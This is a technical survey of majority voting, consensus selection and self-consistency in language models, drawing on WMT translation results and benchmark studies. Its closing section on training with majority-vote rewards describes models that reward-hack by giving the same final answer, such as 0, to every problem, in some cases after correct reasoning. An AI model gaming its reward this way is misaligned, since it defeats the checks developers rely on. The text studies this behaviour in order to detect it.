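The 2025 competition allows a larger comparison, because many teams used MBR decoding or QE reranking and professional annotators rated the results. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) published the automatic ranking first and warned that it might favor systems that used these methods. They combined five judges to limit this bias, but acknowledged that learned metrics correlate with each other and that teams might also have optimized their systems against language-model judges.

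The official findings from Kocmi and colleagues list which techniques each team used, so we can check the warning. The table covers the 14 language pairs that the organizers ranked with learned judges. It leaves out Bhojpuri and Maasai, for which they used only chrF++. It includes every submission that used MBR decoding and every general language model that the organizers simply prompted, provided that annotators rated the system in at least ten of the 14 pairs. The numbers are average ranks among the rated systems, excluding human translations, and 1 is best.

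| System | Uses MBR decoding | Average automatic position | Average human position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algharb | yes | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Wenyiil | yes | 6.0 | 6.6 |
| CommandA-WMT | yes | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| Yolu | yes | 10.4 | 14.5 |
| Laniqo | yes | 13.9 | 17.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | no | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 8.9 | 6.6 |
| Mistral Medium | no | 9.8 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 | no | 10.5 | 6.1 |

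The warning was mostly right. Four of the five systems with MBR decoding ranked lower with human raters than with the metrics, while all five prompted models ranked higher. Yolu fell in all 11 of its language pairs, but Algharb, which used both MBR decoding and QE reranking, rose in eight of 11. Wenyiil fell overall only because of Egyptian Arabic, and rose slightly on average in its other ten pairs. So one can't correct the metric ranking by moving every system that reranks down a few places. All five MBR teams had also tuned their models on preferences between translations, which may have involved metrics, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

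CommandA-WMT allows a closer comparison because the organizers also ran Command A, the model it is based on, without the extra tuning and selection. Annotators rated both in seven of these language pairs, and the automatic ranking put CommandA-WMT ahead in all seven. The annotators' ratings clearly favored CommandA-WMT in three pairs (Czech to Ukrainian, English to Ukrainian and English to Czech) and were too close to call in two. In the other two, Czech to German and English to Egyptian Arabic, the annotators preferred Command A.

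For Egyptian Arabic, the preliminary ranking by Kocmi and colleagues shows that one of the five judges, GPT-4.1, gave its highest scores to Gemini, GPT-4.1 itself, Claude, Command A and DeepSeek. The annotators had the same top five, in a different order. Averaging GPT-4.1's scores with the other judges' scores hid this agreement, and the combined ranking put Shy-hunyuan-MT first. A single case picked with hindsight doesn't make GPT-4.1 a reliable judge, especially of its own translations, but it shows why a developer should look at each judge's scores before averaging them.

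The official findings cite Shy-hunyuan-MT's fall as evidence of metric bias in MBR decoding, but they don't list MBR decoding among the system's techniques. Its developers trained it with metrics as rewards, so its fall is better evidence about that kind of training than about MBR decoding.

### What changed at WMT26

WMT (2026) announced that people would rate all systems except broken ones in the 2026 competition, without the preliminary ranking by automatic metrics that had decided which systems people would see. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the findings paper in the conference program under the subtitle "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". The comparison above does not include that paper's human ranks.

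An automatic ranking of the 2026 systems shows why the human ratings are needed. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), a learned judge ranked human-edited translations first, with an average rank of 1.3, but gave translations that people had written from scratch an average rank of only 13.3. The edited translations may have scored well because they were carefully edited or, if the editors started from machine output, because the judge gives higher scores to text that resembles machine translation. The paper leaves the question to the official human evaluation.

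### A test procedure

A developer can test consensus selection on any kind of text. They should fix the number of samples, the utility function and any weights using one set of prompts, then run the test on another.

**The test should use an unrelated judge** that had no role in training the model, filtering its data or selecting outputs, and that differs from the selecting judge in training data and method. Two language models may still be too similar, as Prometheus and InstructScore were. If the held-out judge uses references, those need checking too. *REBEAL* (2026) ranked nine translation systems before and after swapping names in the references. With chrF, 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order, compared with only 2 or 3 with the learned metrics xCOMET and MetricX. When the references were in the wrong language, the learned metrics' rankings shifted, while chrF's barely changed.

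Consensus selection should be compared with greedy decoding, plain best-of-N and one sample picked at random, using the same samples throughout. Sampled outputs can be worse than greedy ones, and if selection only makes up for that, it beats the random pick but not greedy decoding. Best-of-N with the same judge shows whether agreement adds anything to the judge's score. In a related comparison, *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own method, in which language models judge candidates in pairs and vote, clearly beat scoring each candidate separately.

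**Plot quality against N.** This doesn't require new samples for each point. Suppose a developer has drawn $N$ outputs and ranked them from worst (1) to best ($N$) by the selecting judge, and $q_k$ is the held-out judge's score for the output at rank $k$. The expected held-out score of best-of-$n$, for any smaller $n$, is

$$\sum_{k=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{k-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\; q_k$$

The fraction is the probability that the output at rank $k$ is the best in a random subset of size $n$. This shortcut doesn't work for consensus selection, because an output's agreement depends on the other samples in the subset. The developer instead has to rerun the selection on several random subsets.

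The plot needs a horizontal line for greedy decoding. When Pombal and colleagues increased the number of English-to-Chinese candidates from 20 to 50, chrF under COMET selection rose from 39.75 to 40.35. Without the line, selection would appear to work, although both scores are about three chrF points below greedy decoding.

The developer should list the outputs for which the selecting judge's score rose and the held-out judge's score fell, and those for which the reverse happened. Roughly equal counts suggest noise. If nearly all the disagreements are of the first kind, selection is favoring something that the held-out judge doesn't reward. The developer has to read the outputs to tell whether that is better phrasing or an exploit.

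**A script can check facts by rule.** It can compare numbers, dates and names with the source, run code against tests, or verify a required format. It should also check the greedy outputs, to show whether selection increases the error rate. A person should still review the mismatches.

**People can rate a blind sample.** Raters should see the selected output and the greedy one for the same prompt, in random order and without labels. If people truly prefer the selected output in 60% of comparisons, excluding ties, a study needs about 195 untied comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference at the 5% significance level. At 55%, it needs about 780. Ties increase the number of prompts required. In the chat study described earlier, volunteers had a preference in only 28 of 60 comparisons.

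Ratings are most informative where the outputs differ. The WMT25 organizers had annotators rate only the half of the test set where systems' translations varied most. A developer who oversamples disagreements between judges in this way has to weight the results afterwards. Suppose the judges disagree on 35% of prompts, and there the selected output loses by 20 percentage points, while on the other 65% it wins by 15. The overall margin is

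$$0.35 \times (-20) + 0.65 \times 15 = +2.75$$

Without the weights, a sample made up half of disagreements would give −2.5 and reverse the conclusion.

Human ratings can go wrong too. At WMT25, every segment was annotated twice, and all of a language's annotators rated a shared set of texts, so the organizers could measure how much people disagreed. A later review of the Serbian ratings found that some annotators had marked every word as an error because a translation used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Scores for such segments ranged from 10 to 90. Raters therefore need to know in advance how heavily to penalize such a problem, and a short trial with two or three people will usually reveal problems the instructions missed.

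## When the samples share the same error

The case for voting rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose the members of a jury vote on a yes-or-no question, each is right with the same probability, and their errors are independent. If that probability is above one half, a majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculate that 11 voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 75% of the time, and 101 such voters do so 98% of the time. If the probability is below one half, a larger jury does worse. When each of 11 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

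With more than two options, the correct answer can win with far less than half the votes. List and Goodin prove that it only has to be more probable than each wrong answer. In one of their examples, each voter picks the correct answer 35% of the time and the four wrong answers 20%, 15%, 15% and 15% of the time. The correct answer wins outright 51% of the time with 11 voters, 88% with 51 and 97% with 101. Voting can therefore select the correct answer even when a model is wrong almost two thirds of the time, if its errors are spread across different wrong answers.

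### How much the votes are worth

Samples drawn with different random seeds don't influence each other, but they all come from the same model reading the same question, and a question that misleads the model once will probably mislead it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such influences common causes and explains why they are hard to remove from the theorem. For any single question, the votes may be independent, but on a misleading question each voter is right less than half the time, so the theorem's premise that voters are more often right than wrong fails. Averaged over many questions, each voter may be right 60% of the time, but one error is a sign that the question is misleading, so the votes are correlated and the premise of independence fails.

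A formula from survey statistics, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to Kish (1965), converts this correlation into an *effective number of votes*:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation across questions between two samples' correctness (1 for right, 0 for wrong). *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives the example of eight samples with $\rho = 0.3$, which are worth about 2.6 independent votes. As the number of samples $N$ grows, the effective number of votes approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation no number of samples is worth more than about 3.3 votes.

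The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes, and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance. The derivation in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows that this variance follows the rule described earlier for the error of an average of correlated metrics.

Two models can have the same variance in accuracy across questions and still differ in how often the vote is right. For example, on a set of yes-or-no questions, model A might be right 88% of the time on half the questions and 32% of the time on the other half. Model B might be right 74% of the time on four fifths of the questions and 4% of the time on the rest.

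| | Accuracy of one sample | ρ | Accuracy of 11 votes | Accuracy of unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent votes | 60% | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Model A | 60% | 0.33 | 55% | 50% |
| Model B | 60% | 0.33 | 77% | 80% |

The formula equates 11 samples from either model with 2.6 independent votes. Yet voting makes model A less accurate and helps model B slightly more than 11 independent votes would. With many samples, the accuracy of voting depends only on the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, which $\rho$ does not determine.

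The formula also doesn't distinguish between different wrong answers. It counts two samples as sharing an error even when they give different wrong answers, which splits the vote against the correct one.

### Measuring whether wrong answers match

Althoubi measures this second property with a *collision index*, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, the index is

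$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose two of eight samples give the correct answer, 12. If the other six are 15, 15, 15, 15, 18 and 20, the index is $(4 \times 3)/(6 \times 5) = 0.4$, and 15 wins the vote four to two. If the six wrong answers are all different, the index is 0 and the correct answer wins with two votes. The model's accuracy is 25% in both cases.

In September 2026, Althoubi used the index to test how reasoning affects a model's errors. Comparisons between reasoning models and other models are hard to interpret because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Qwen3, a family of open models, avoids this problem because its reasoning mode can be switched on or off without changing the weights. Althoubi ran the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters in both modes, plus four other models, on 1,171 problems. Eight samples per problem from each setup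 gave 74,944 samples, half of them from Qwen3. The table shows the average collision index for the two Qwen3 models.

| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME (competition math) | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC (competition math) | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
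| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often with reasoning on. On the math problems, the models also produced about half as many distinct answers. The ten comparisons come from only two models, so they aren't independent. The large jump on AMC is unreliable because few AMC problems had enough errors both with reasoning on and with it off.

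With reasoning on, a model gets the easier problems right, so its remaining errors come from harder ones, where a tempting wrong answer may be more common, which could by itself raise the index. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes made at least two errors. The index still rose in all nine comparisons with enough data, and by nearly as much.

Reasoning also left far fewer problems on which the vote could go wrong. When most of the samples are correct, the distribution of errors hardly matters, and voting almost never selected a wrong answer on these problems. The share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct fell in all ten comparisons, from an average of 36.9% with reasoning off to 13.6% with it on.

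The second effect is larger, so reasoning is well worth using, but the first may make the remaining errors harder to fix. Across all models, when only a minority of samples were correct, voting selected the correct answer 9.8% of the time with reasoning and 14.4% without, though the difference could be due to chance. On MATH-500, voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score for both groups of models.

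Agreement also predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning on. For the smaller Qwen3 model on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.952 with reasoning off and 0.918 with it on. AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher agreement than a randomly chosen wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Agreement on hard science questions

GPQA Diamond, one of the benchmarks in the table, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions with deliberately plausible wrong options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports results from 64 samples per question with two small models without a reasoning mode. Voting lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

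These results are compatible because the gains were larger than the losses. If 30% of a model's samples are correct and 50% share a wrong answer, voting with many samples lowers accuracy on that question from 30% to almost zero. If those percentages are reversed, voting raises accuracy from 50% to almost 100%. A few questions gained 66 points or more, while the worst loss was 47 points. The percentages of harmed questions make the harm look worse than it was, because a drop in accuracy from 2% to zero counts as much as a drop from 45% to zero.

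Trusting the vote only when the samples agree doesn't reliably avoid the losses. When at least 75% of the samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time and Llama's only 28.6%. A rule that accepted the most common of eight answers if six agreed, and otherwise drew all 64 samples, was almost exactly as accurate as always drawing 64. It used 29% to 37% fewer samples, so checking for agreement saved computation but didn't identify the wrong votes.

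Larger models have the same problem. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 graduate students drew from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the shared answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. An answer with this much agreement was therefore right 52% of the time, only slightly more often than the majority answer overall, which was right 48% of the time. Samples from the smaller GPT-4.1 mini agreed less often, and the shared answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement cases, or 28% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

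GPT-4.1 is an old model, and some of the questions may have a wrong answer key. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* cites a study of newer models, in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. Of the errors, 60% stayed the same across at least 80% of rephrased versions of the question. Stronger models make fewer errors, but most of the errors in that study would still look reliable in a consistency check.

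Some of the agreement between samples on multiple-choice questions comes from the position of the options rather than their content. Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions and found that the majority answer had the same content under every order for only 35% of them with GPT-4.1 mini and 56% with GPT-4.1. Both models chose option D too rarely, whatever it contained. Shuffling the options separately for each sample should help, because a preference for a position would then spread the votes over different answers. Ding used shuffling only to diagnose the problem, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

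In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often samples would agree on wrong answers if each were drawn independently from a fixed set of preferences for that question. They estimated the preferences from other runs on the same question, so that no run was used to predict its own result. Independent draws reproduced nearly all the agreement for five open models. For the GPT-4.1 models, they reproduced 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME. The remainder may reflect differences among the students' prompts, since the GPT-4.1 data came from Ding's collection, whereas Zhang and colleagues sampled the open models under one fixed procedure.

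So for the open models, the samples are about as independent as random draws can be. The shared errors come from which answers the model is most likely to give, and drawing more samples can't change that.

### Errors that repeat every time

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this a *self-consistent error*. They took a model's greedy answer to a trivia or science question, sampled 15 more, and counted an error as self-consistent if all 16 meant the same thing.

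Self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly as models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families got larger, while other errors became much less common. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the bigger models' errors. Consensus selection can't correct them, and training a model on its own consensus would reward them.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the meanings of sampled answers vary, could flag these errors. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC was 0.88 when the errors varied between samples but 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, when they were self-consistent. This failure is partly built into the test, because an error counts as self-consistent only if the samples don't vary. It is more informative that other signals also got worse, including classifiers trained on the model's internal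 activity, though these still did better than guessing.

Tan and colleagues ran each answer through a second model, trained a classifier on that model's internal activity, and combined it with the classifier for the original model. This improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all eight tests where the training and test questions came from the same dataset. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, for example, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87. The method needs labeled examples and access to both models' internals, and some of the improvement may come from using a larger second model.

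### Weighting votes by confidence

If a model is less certain when it is wrong, giving its confident samples more weight should correct some votes. Althoubi tested seven versions of this idea on eight models and five benchmarks, for a total of 280 combinations. The weights came from signals such as the probability of the answer, the length of the response and the number of hedging words. After correction for the number of tests, none beat a plain vote. Without the correction, five passed the usual threshold for significance, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

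Weighted and plain voting gave the same result in 98.5% of cases, and in the rest the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. If a wrong answer leads by five votes to three, for example, the three correct samples need an average weight two thirds higher than the wrong ones just to tie. Wang and colleagues also found almost no difference when they weighted votes by probability in 2022. Methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote may work better, but Althoubi did not test them.

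*When Self-Consistency Backfires* suggests why confidence helps so little. It compares the probability of the option letter that Qwen2.5-7B chose with the probability of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the chosen letter was typically hundreds of millions of times more probable. The model's reasoning seems to have settled the answer before it writes the letter.

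Across the whole benchmark, correct samples had high confidence slightly more often than wrong ones, by about 6 percentage points, but there was no detectable difference among samples for the same question. Confidence may therefore help identify questions that are easy for a model, but a vote has to select the right answer from several answers to the same question.

A signal's meaning can reverse when the reasoning mode changes. In the smaller Qwen3 model, a higher probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A developer who tuned the weights in one mode and then switched to the other would have favored the wrong samples.

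### Varying the prompts

Another proposal is to vary how the samples approach the problem. Nitarach tried this in the third AI Mathematical Olympiad, a 2026 competition with 50 olympiad-level problems. The system drew eight samples per problem from gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and chose an answer by vote. With the same prompt for every sample, it solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7.

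Nitarach then mixed in three other prompts, which told the model to try small cases first, work backwards, or classify the problem before solving it.

| Samples with the original prompt | Samples with the other prompts | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 39.3 (average of 21 runs) |
| 5 | 3 | 40 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 6 | 38 |

Nitarach concludes that more variety makes the results worse. The table doesn't support that, because each mixture had only one run and the differences are within ordinary variation. The three mixtures also average 39.3, the same as the original prompt. A fifth prompt, which told the model to write code first, shows how misleading a single run can be. With it, the model solved 41 problems on the first run, the best result of any alternative, and then 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

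The other prompts seemed weaker alone, solving 37, 39 and 36 problems. Any benefit from varied errors has to make up for the loss from using weaker prompts. Changing the model mattered much more in this system. A smaller version, gpt-oss-20b, solved 31 problems on average with the same number of samples.

Nitarach offers a further explanation, that random sampling had already removed all correlation between errors. As evidence, the paper reports 19 estimates of $\rho$, every one of them negative. But the method computes $\rho$ separately for each problem, using only that problem's own share of correct samples, and the algebra then reduces to

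$$\hat\rho = -\frac{1}{N-1}$$

for any mixture of right and wrong samples. With eight samples, the estimate is always −0.143. It also leaves out the problems on which every sample was right or every sample was wrong, which is where the correlation would be most visible. The competition therefore shows that these particular prompts didn't help noticeably, but it doesn't show why.

### Asking different models

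Samples from different models should share fewer errors than samples from a single model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this by having 28 language models each approve or reject the same factual claims, math solutions, computer programs and answers to trick questions.

They estimated a *latent correlation*, assuming that each model gives an item a hidden score and approves it if the score passes a cutoff. The correlation is between these hidden scores, so using it as $\rho$ in the formula for effective votes would exaggerate the dependence. Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and a majority of three was hardly better than a single sample. The average latent correlation between open models from different families was about 0.6.

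That is a real improvement, but it still limits what a vote can do. If every voter is right with probability $p$ above one half, and every pair has the same latent correlation $r$, the error rate of an unlimited number of voters is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For voters who are each wrong 20% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 leaves an error rate of about 14%.

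Li and Hai also show that a simple majority is often the wrong rule when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If approving a faulty program is worse than rejecting a good one, a panel should require more than a simple majority to approve. Setting the threshold according to the relative harm of the two mistakes reduced the panels' average loss by 13%, even under the false assumption that errors were independent. Accounting for the measured correlations reduced it by a further 3%.

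Models can share the same errors on questions of fact. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models without internet access on 305 multiple-choice questions. A vote among all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

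The 15 models had an average accuracy of 0.746. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, so weak voters alone can't explain the vote's score of 0.843. Manrique and colleagues are therefore right to blame shared errors, but they go too far in saying that voting doesn't help. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and was almost 10 points above their average, which makes it a sensible choice unless one already knows which model is best. Manrique and colleagues did not report a vote among only the strongest models.

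Combining good judges doesn't guarantee much improvement in accuracy. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small language models as judges, reports results for every possible panel of three from the five best. The top panel was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

Tan and colleagues reported a much lower figure for overlap between models, but it isn't directly comparable with the Colombian figure of 87%. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. That percentage is based on all of those questions, including the ones Llama got right, whereas the 87% covers only models that were wrong. A second model will often avoid the first one's mistake, but if it also fails, it may well choose the same wrong answer.

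Ding found the same pattern in a small test with GPT-4.1 and three Claude models. On the 14 questions that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 10 times (71%), compared with the 38% expected if their choices had been unrelated. All four models missed the same six of the 46 questions, although a faulty answer key could explain some of those.

A developer also can't assume that models are independent because different companies made them. *Hidden Clones* shows that the many votes from a large family of models with highly correlated errors can be worth only about one vote, and proposes voting within each family before voting across families. But in the Colombian study, models grouped by ability more than by company, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet. Li and Hai likewise found no clear effect of family after adjusting for ability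 and type of task. As with metrics, comparing the errors themselves is safer.

### Evidence from outside the samples

Suppose eight samples agree, and past experience shows that such answers are right 52% of the time, as with GPT-4.1 on the science questions. A ninth sample would probably agree whether or not the answer is right. If it agrees 95% of the time when the answer is right and 93% of the time when it is wrong, its support raises the probability only to 52.5%. Now suppose a test passes 95% of right answers but only 20% of wrong ones. An answer that passes is right with probability

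$$\frac{0.52 \times 0.95}{0.52 \times 0.95 + 0.48 \times 0.20} \approx 84\%$$

So the best check is one that a wrong but popular answer is likely to fail.

Running code can provide such a check, depending on what the code does. A program that calculates an answer prevents slips in arithmetic. Ma and Zhang's programs calculated answers in this way, and they corrected some majority votes without making any correct vote wrong. But if the model has misread the question, the program will calculate the wrong quantity every time. All of Nitarach's samples could write and run Python, and the vote still missed about 11 of the 50 problems. A program that substitutes the answer into the original conditions can catch more errors, especially if a person wrote the conditions or tests.

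According to the competition's organizers, 20 samples from gpt-oss-120b included a correct answer for about 45 or 46 of the 50 problems. Nitarach's best run, with eight samples, solved 42, so there is room for improvement. Nitarach suggests checking answers against the problem's constraints but did not test this.

Questions of fact need a source, because voting can't supply information that none of the models have. Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian benchmark concerned a 2024 court ruling too recent for the models' training data, or a resolution whose text they hadn't been given. Looking up these documents can provide the missing information. The models' own citations are not a substitute, because only about half of the laws and rulings cited in the longer written answers were correct. The rest were the wrong ones or didn't exist.

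Manrique and colleagues recommend connecting models to authoritative sources, but did not test this. They cite an American study in which commercial legal tools that search for documents still gave wrong answers 17% to 33% of the time. Searching can also create a new shared error, because samples based on the same outdated statute will agree on an outdated answer. Someone therefore has to check that the document is current and applies to the case.

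## Training a model on its own consensus

The methods so far select among the outputs of a fixed model. A developer can also use the vote to train the model, by rewarding every response that matches the majority answer. This requires no answer key and could make a single response about as accurate as a vote. With a fixed model, an error that appears in 30% of the samples stays at about 30% however often the developer repeats the vote. But during training, the model can increase its reward by making its samples agree more, even on a wrong answer, so it can exploit agreement in the same way as a judge's score.

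### The training loop

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, call their version *self-rewarded training*. Each step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of problems without answers.
2. Have the current model write several responses to each problem.
3. Find the most common final answer to each problem.
4. Give a reward of 1 to every response with that answer and 0 to the rest.
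5. Update the model's weights once to make the rewarded responses more likely, then start again with the updated model.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on math problems differs only in steps 3 and 4, where it compares each response with an answer key. When developers run the loop on the questions they want answered, they call it *test-time reinforcement learning*.

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to some problem 60% of the time and the correct answer 40% of the time. Training usually includes a KL penalty, here with weight $\beta$ and the current model as the reference. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the ideal update then changes the majority answer's probability from $p$ to

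$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

Each round therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 2 and the wrong answer wins every vote, the probabilities change like this:

| Round | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% |

The average reward equals the majority answer's share, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.98 while accuracy falls from 40% to 2%. If the correct answer had started with a 60% share, the reward would have followed the same path. Real training takes one partial step per round, so the change is slower.

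### Why the most probable answer takes over

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *PowerFlow* that under this kind of training, the probability of the model's most probable answer tends to 1. They assume finitely many possible answers, all with nonzero probability at the start and one strictly more probable than the rest. They also assume that every round makes the ideal update for the average result of the vote, with the penalty measured from the current model.

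The main step of the proof compares the leading answer with any rival. For every set of samples in which the rival wins the vote, swapping the two answers gives a set in which the leader wins. The second set is more probable because each sample is more likely to contain the leader than the rival. The leader therefore earns more reward on average, and its lead grows every round, whether or not it is correct.

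He et al. reach the same conclusion by assuming instead that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more probable.

According to *SIMIT* (2026), which proposes a method for training vision-language models at test time, repeating the exact update leaves the probabilities unchanged after the first round when the penalty measures distance from the original model instead of the current one. In the example, the wrong answer's probability would stop at 75%. But a weak penalty gives no real protection. Shafayat and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001, which would allow the odds to grow by a factor of $e^{1000}$.

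Real votes also use a limited number of samples, so the less probable answer sometimes wins. In the example, the correct answer wins the first vote 29% of the time with 8 samples and 13% of the time with 32, if ties are broken at random. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish this sampling error from cases where the model's most probable answer is wrong. As with a fixed model, drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error. Their training method makes more cautious updates where the vote is split. It matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 settings, but they say it can't identify a decisive majority that is wrong.

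A large wrong majority is very unlikely to lose its lead by chance. *SIMIT* also gives a lower bound on the probability that the initial leader stays ahead. If a wrong answer starts at 80% and each vote uses 32 samples, then under this bound it has at least a 98% chance of remaining the most probable answer for 100 rounds.

### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of math problems, using 16 problems per step and 32 responses to each problem. They tested it on competition problems outside the training sets. When the model trained on 12,000 problems from the MATH dataset or 919 from past AIME competitions, rewarding the majority answer worked about as well as using an answer key. With each of the three training sets, peak accuracy was about double the original model's.

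On the third set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 harder problems, accuracy initially rose about as fast as with an answer key. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with the answer key, and then collapsed. At the same point, the reward jumped and the model moved sharply away from its original behavior. By step 1,200, the model answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by incoherent text. Asked how many perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5, it responded with the word "espionage" followed by the answer 1.

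A model can earn full reward on every response by giving the same answer to every problem, because every vote is then unanimous. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data also led to collapse.

He et al. tested whether better settings could prevent this. They trained a small Qwen3 model with DAPO, using majority voting and four rewards based on the model's confidence, and varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of responses. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. With the most stable combination they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, while some of the confidence rewards quickly led to very short or repetitive responses.

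### Correct reasoning, wrong final answer

A model can collapse into giving the same answer to every problem rather than writing nonsense. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with majority rewards. Accuracy rose, then collapsed after about 500 steps. By step 846, the model's final answer was 0 regardless of the problem.

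One problem was how to prepare a sugar solution of a certain concentration. The model correctly calculated that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but gave 0 as its final answer. Another problem was to find the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction proportional to its speed. The model derived the correct formula, $\tau_0/k$, and again answered 0. Each response earned the full reward of 1.0 because every other response to the same problem also had 0 as its final answer.

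The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model could keep its correct reasoning and still earn full reward. Someone who read only the reasoning might not notice anything wrong, and a consistency check on one problem would show perfect agreement. The exploit is obvious when one compares different problems, because the model gives the same answer to a sugar calculation and a question about a wheel. A developer can watch for it by counting how often each final answer appears across unrelated problems.

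Rahman and colleagues also found that the early gains do not occur in every model. Majority rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra mathematical training, on both math and science. The other models they tested showed no lasting improvement.

### Why wrong votes can still help

Majority rewards can double a model's accuracy partly by strengthening the answers it already prefers, since a model that is right 60% of the time on some problem can become right nearly every time. But this doesn't explain improvement on problems where the majority was wrong. He et al. saw such improvement in a small experiment with a confidence reward. They trained a model separately on six problems for which its highest-reward response was mostly wrong, yet its answers to two other problems changed from wrong to right.

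*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) proposed an explanation. Each training step adds up the changes computed from many problems and applies the sum to one shared set of weights. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little damage by itself, and the total damage depends on whether the wrong labels all push the weights in the same direction.

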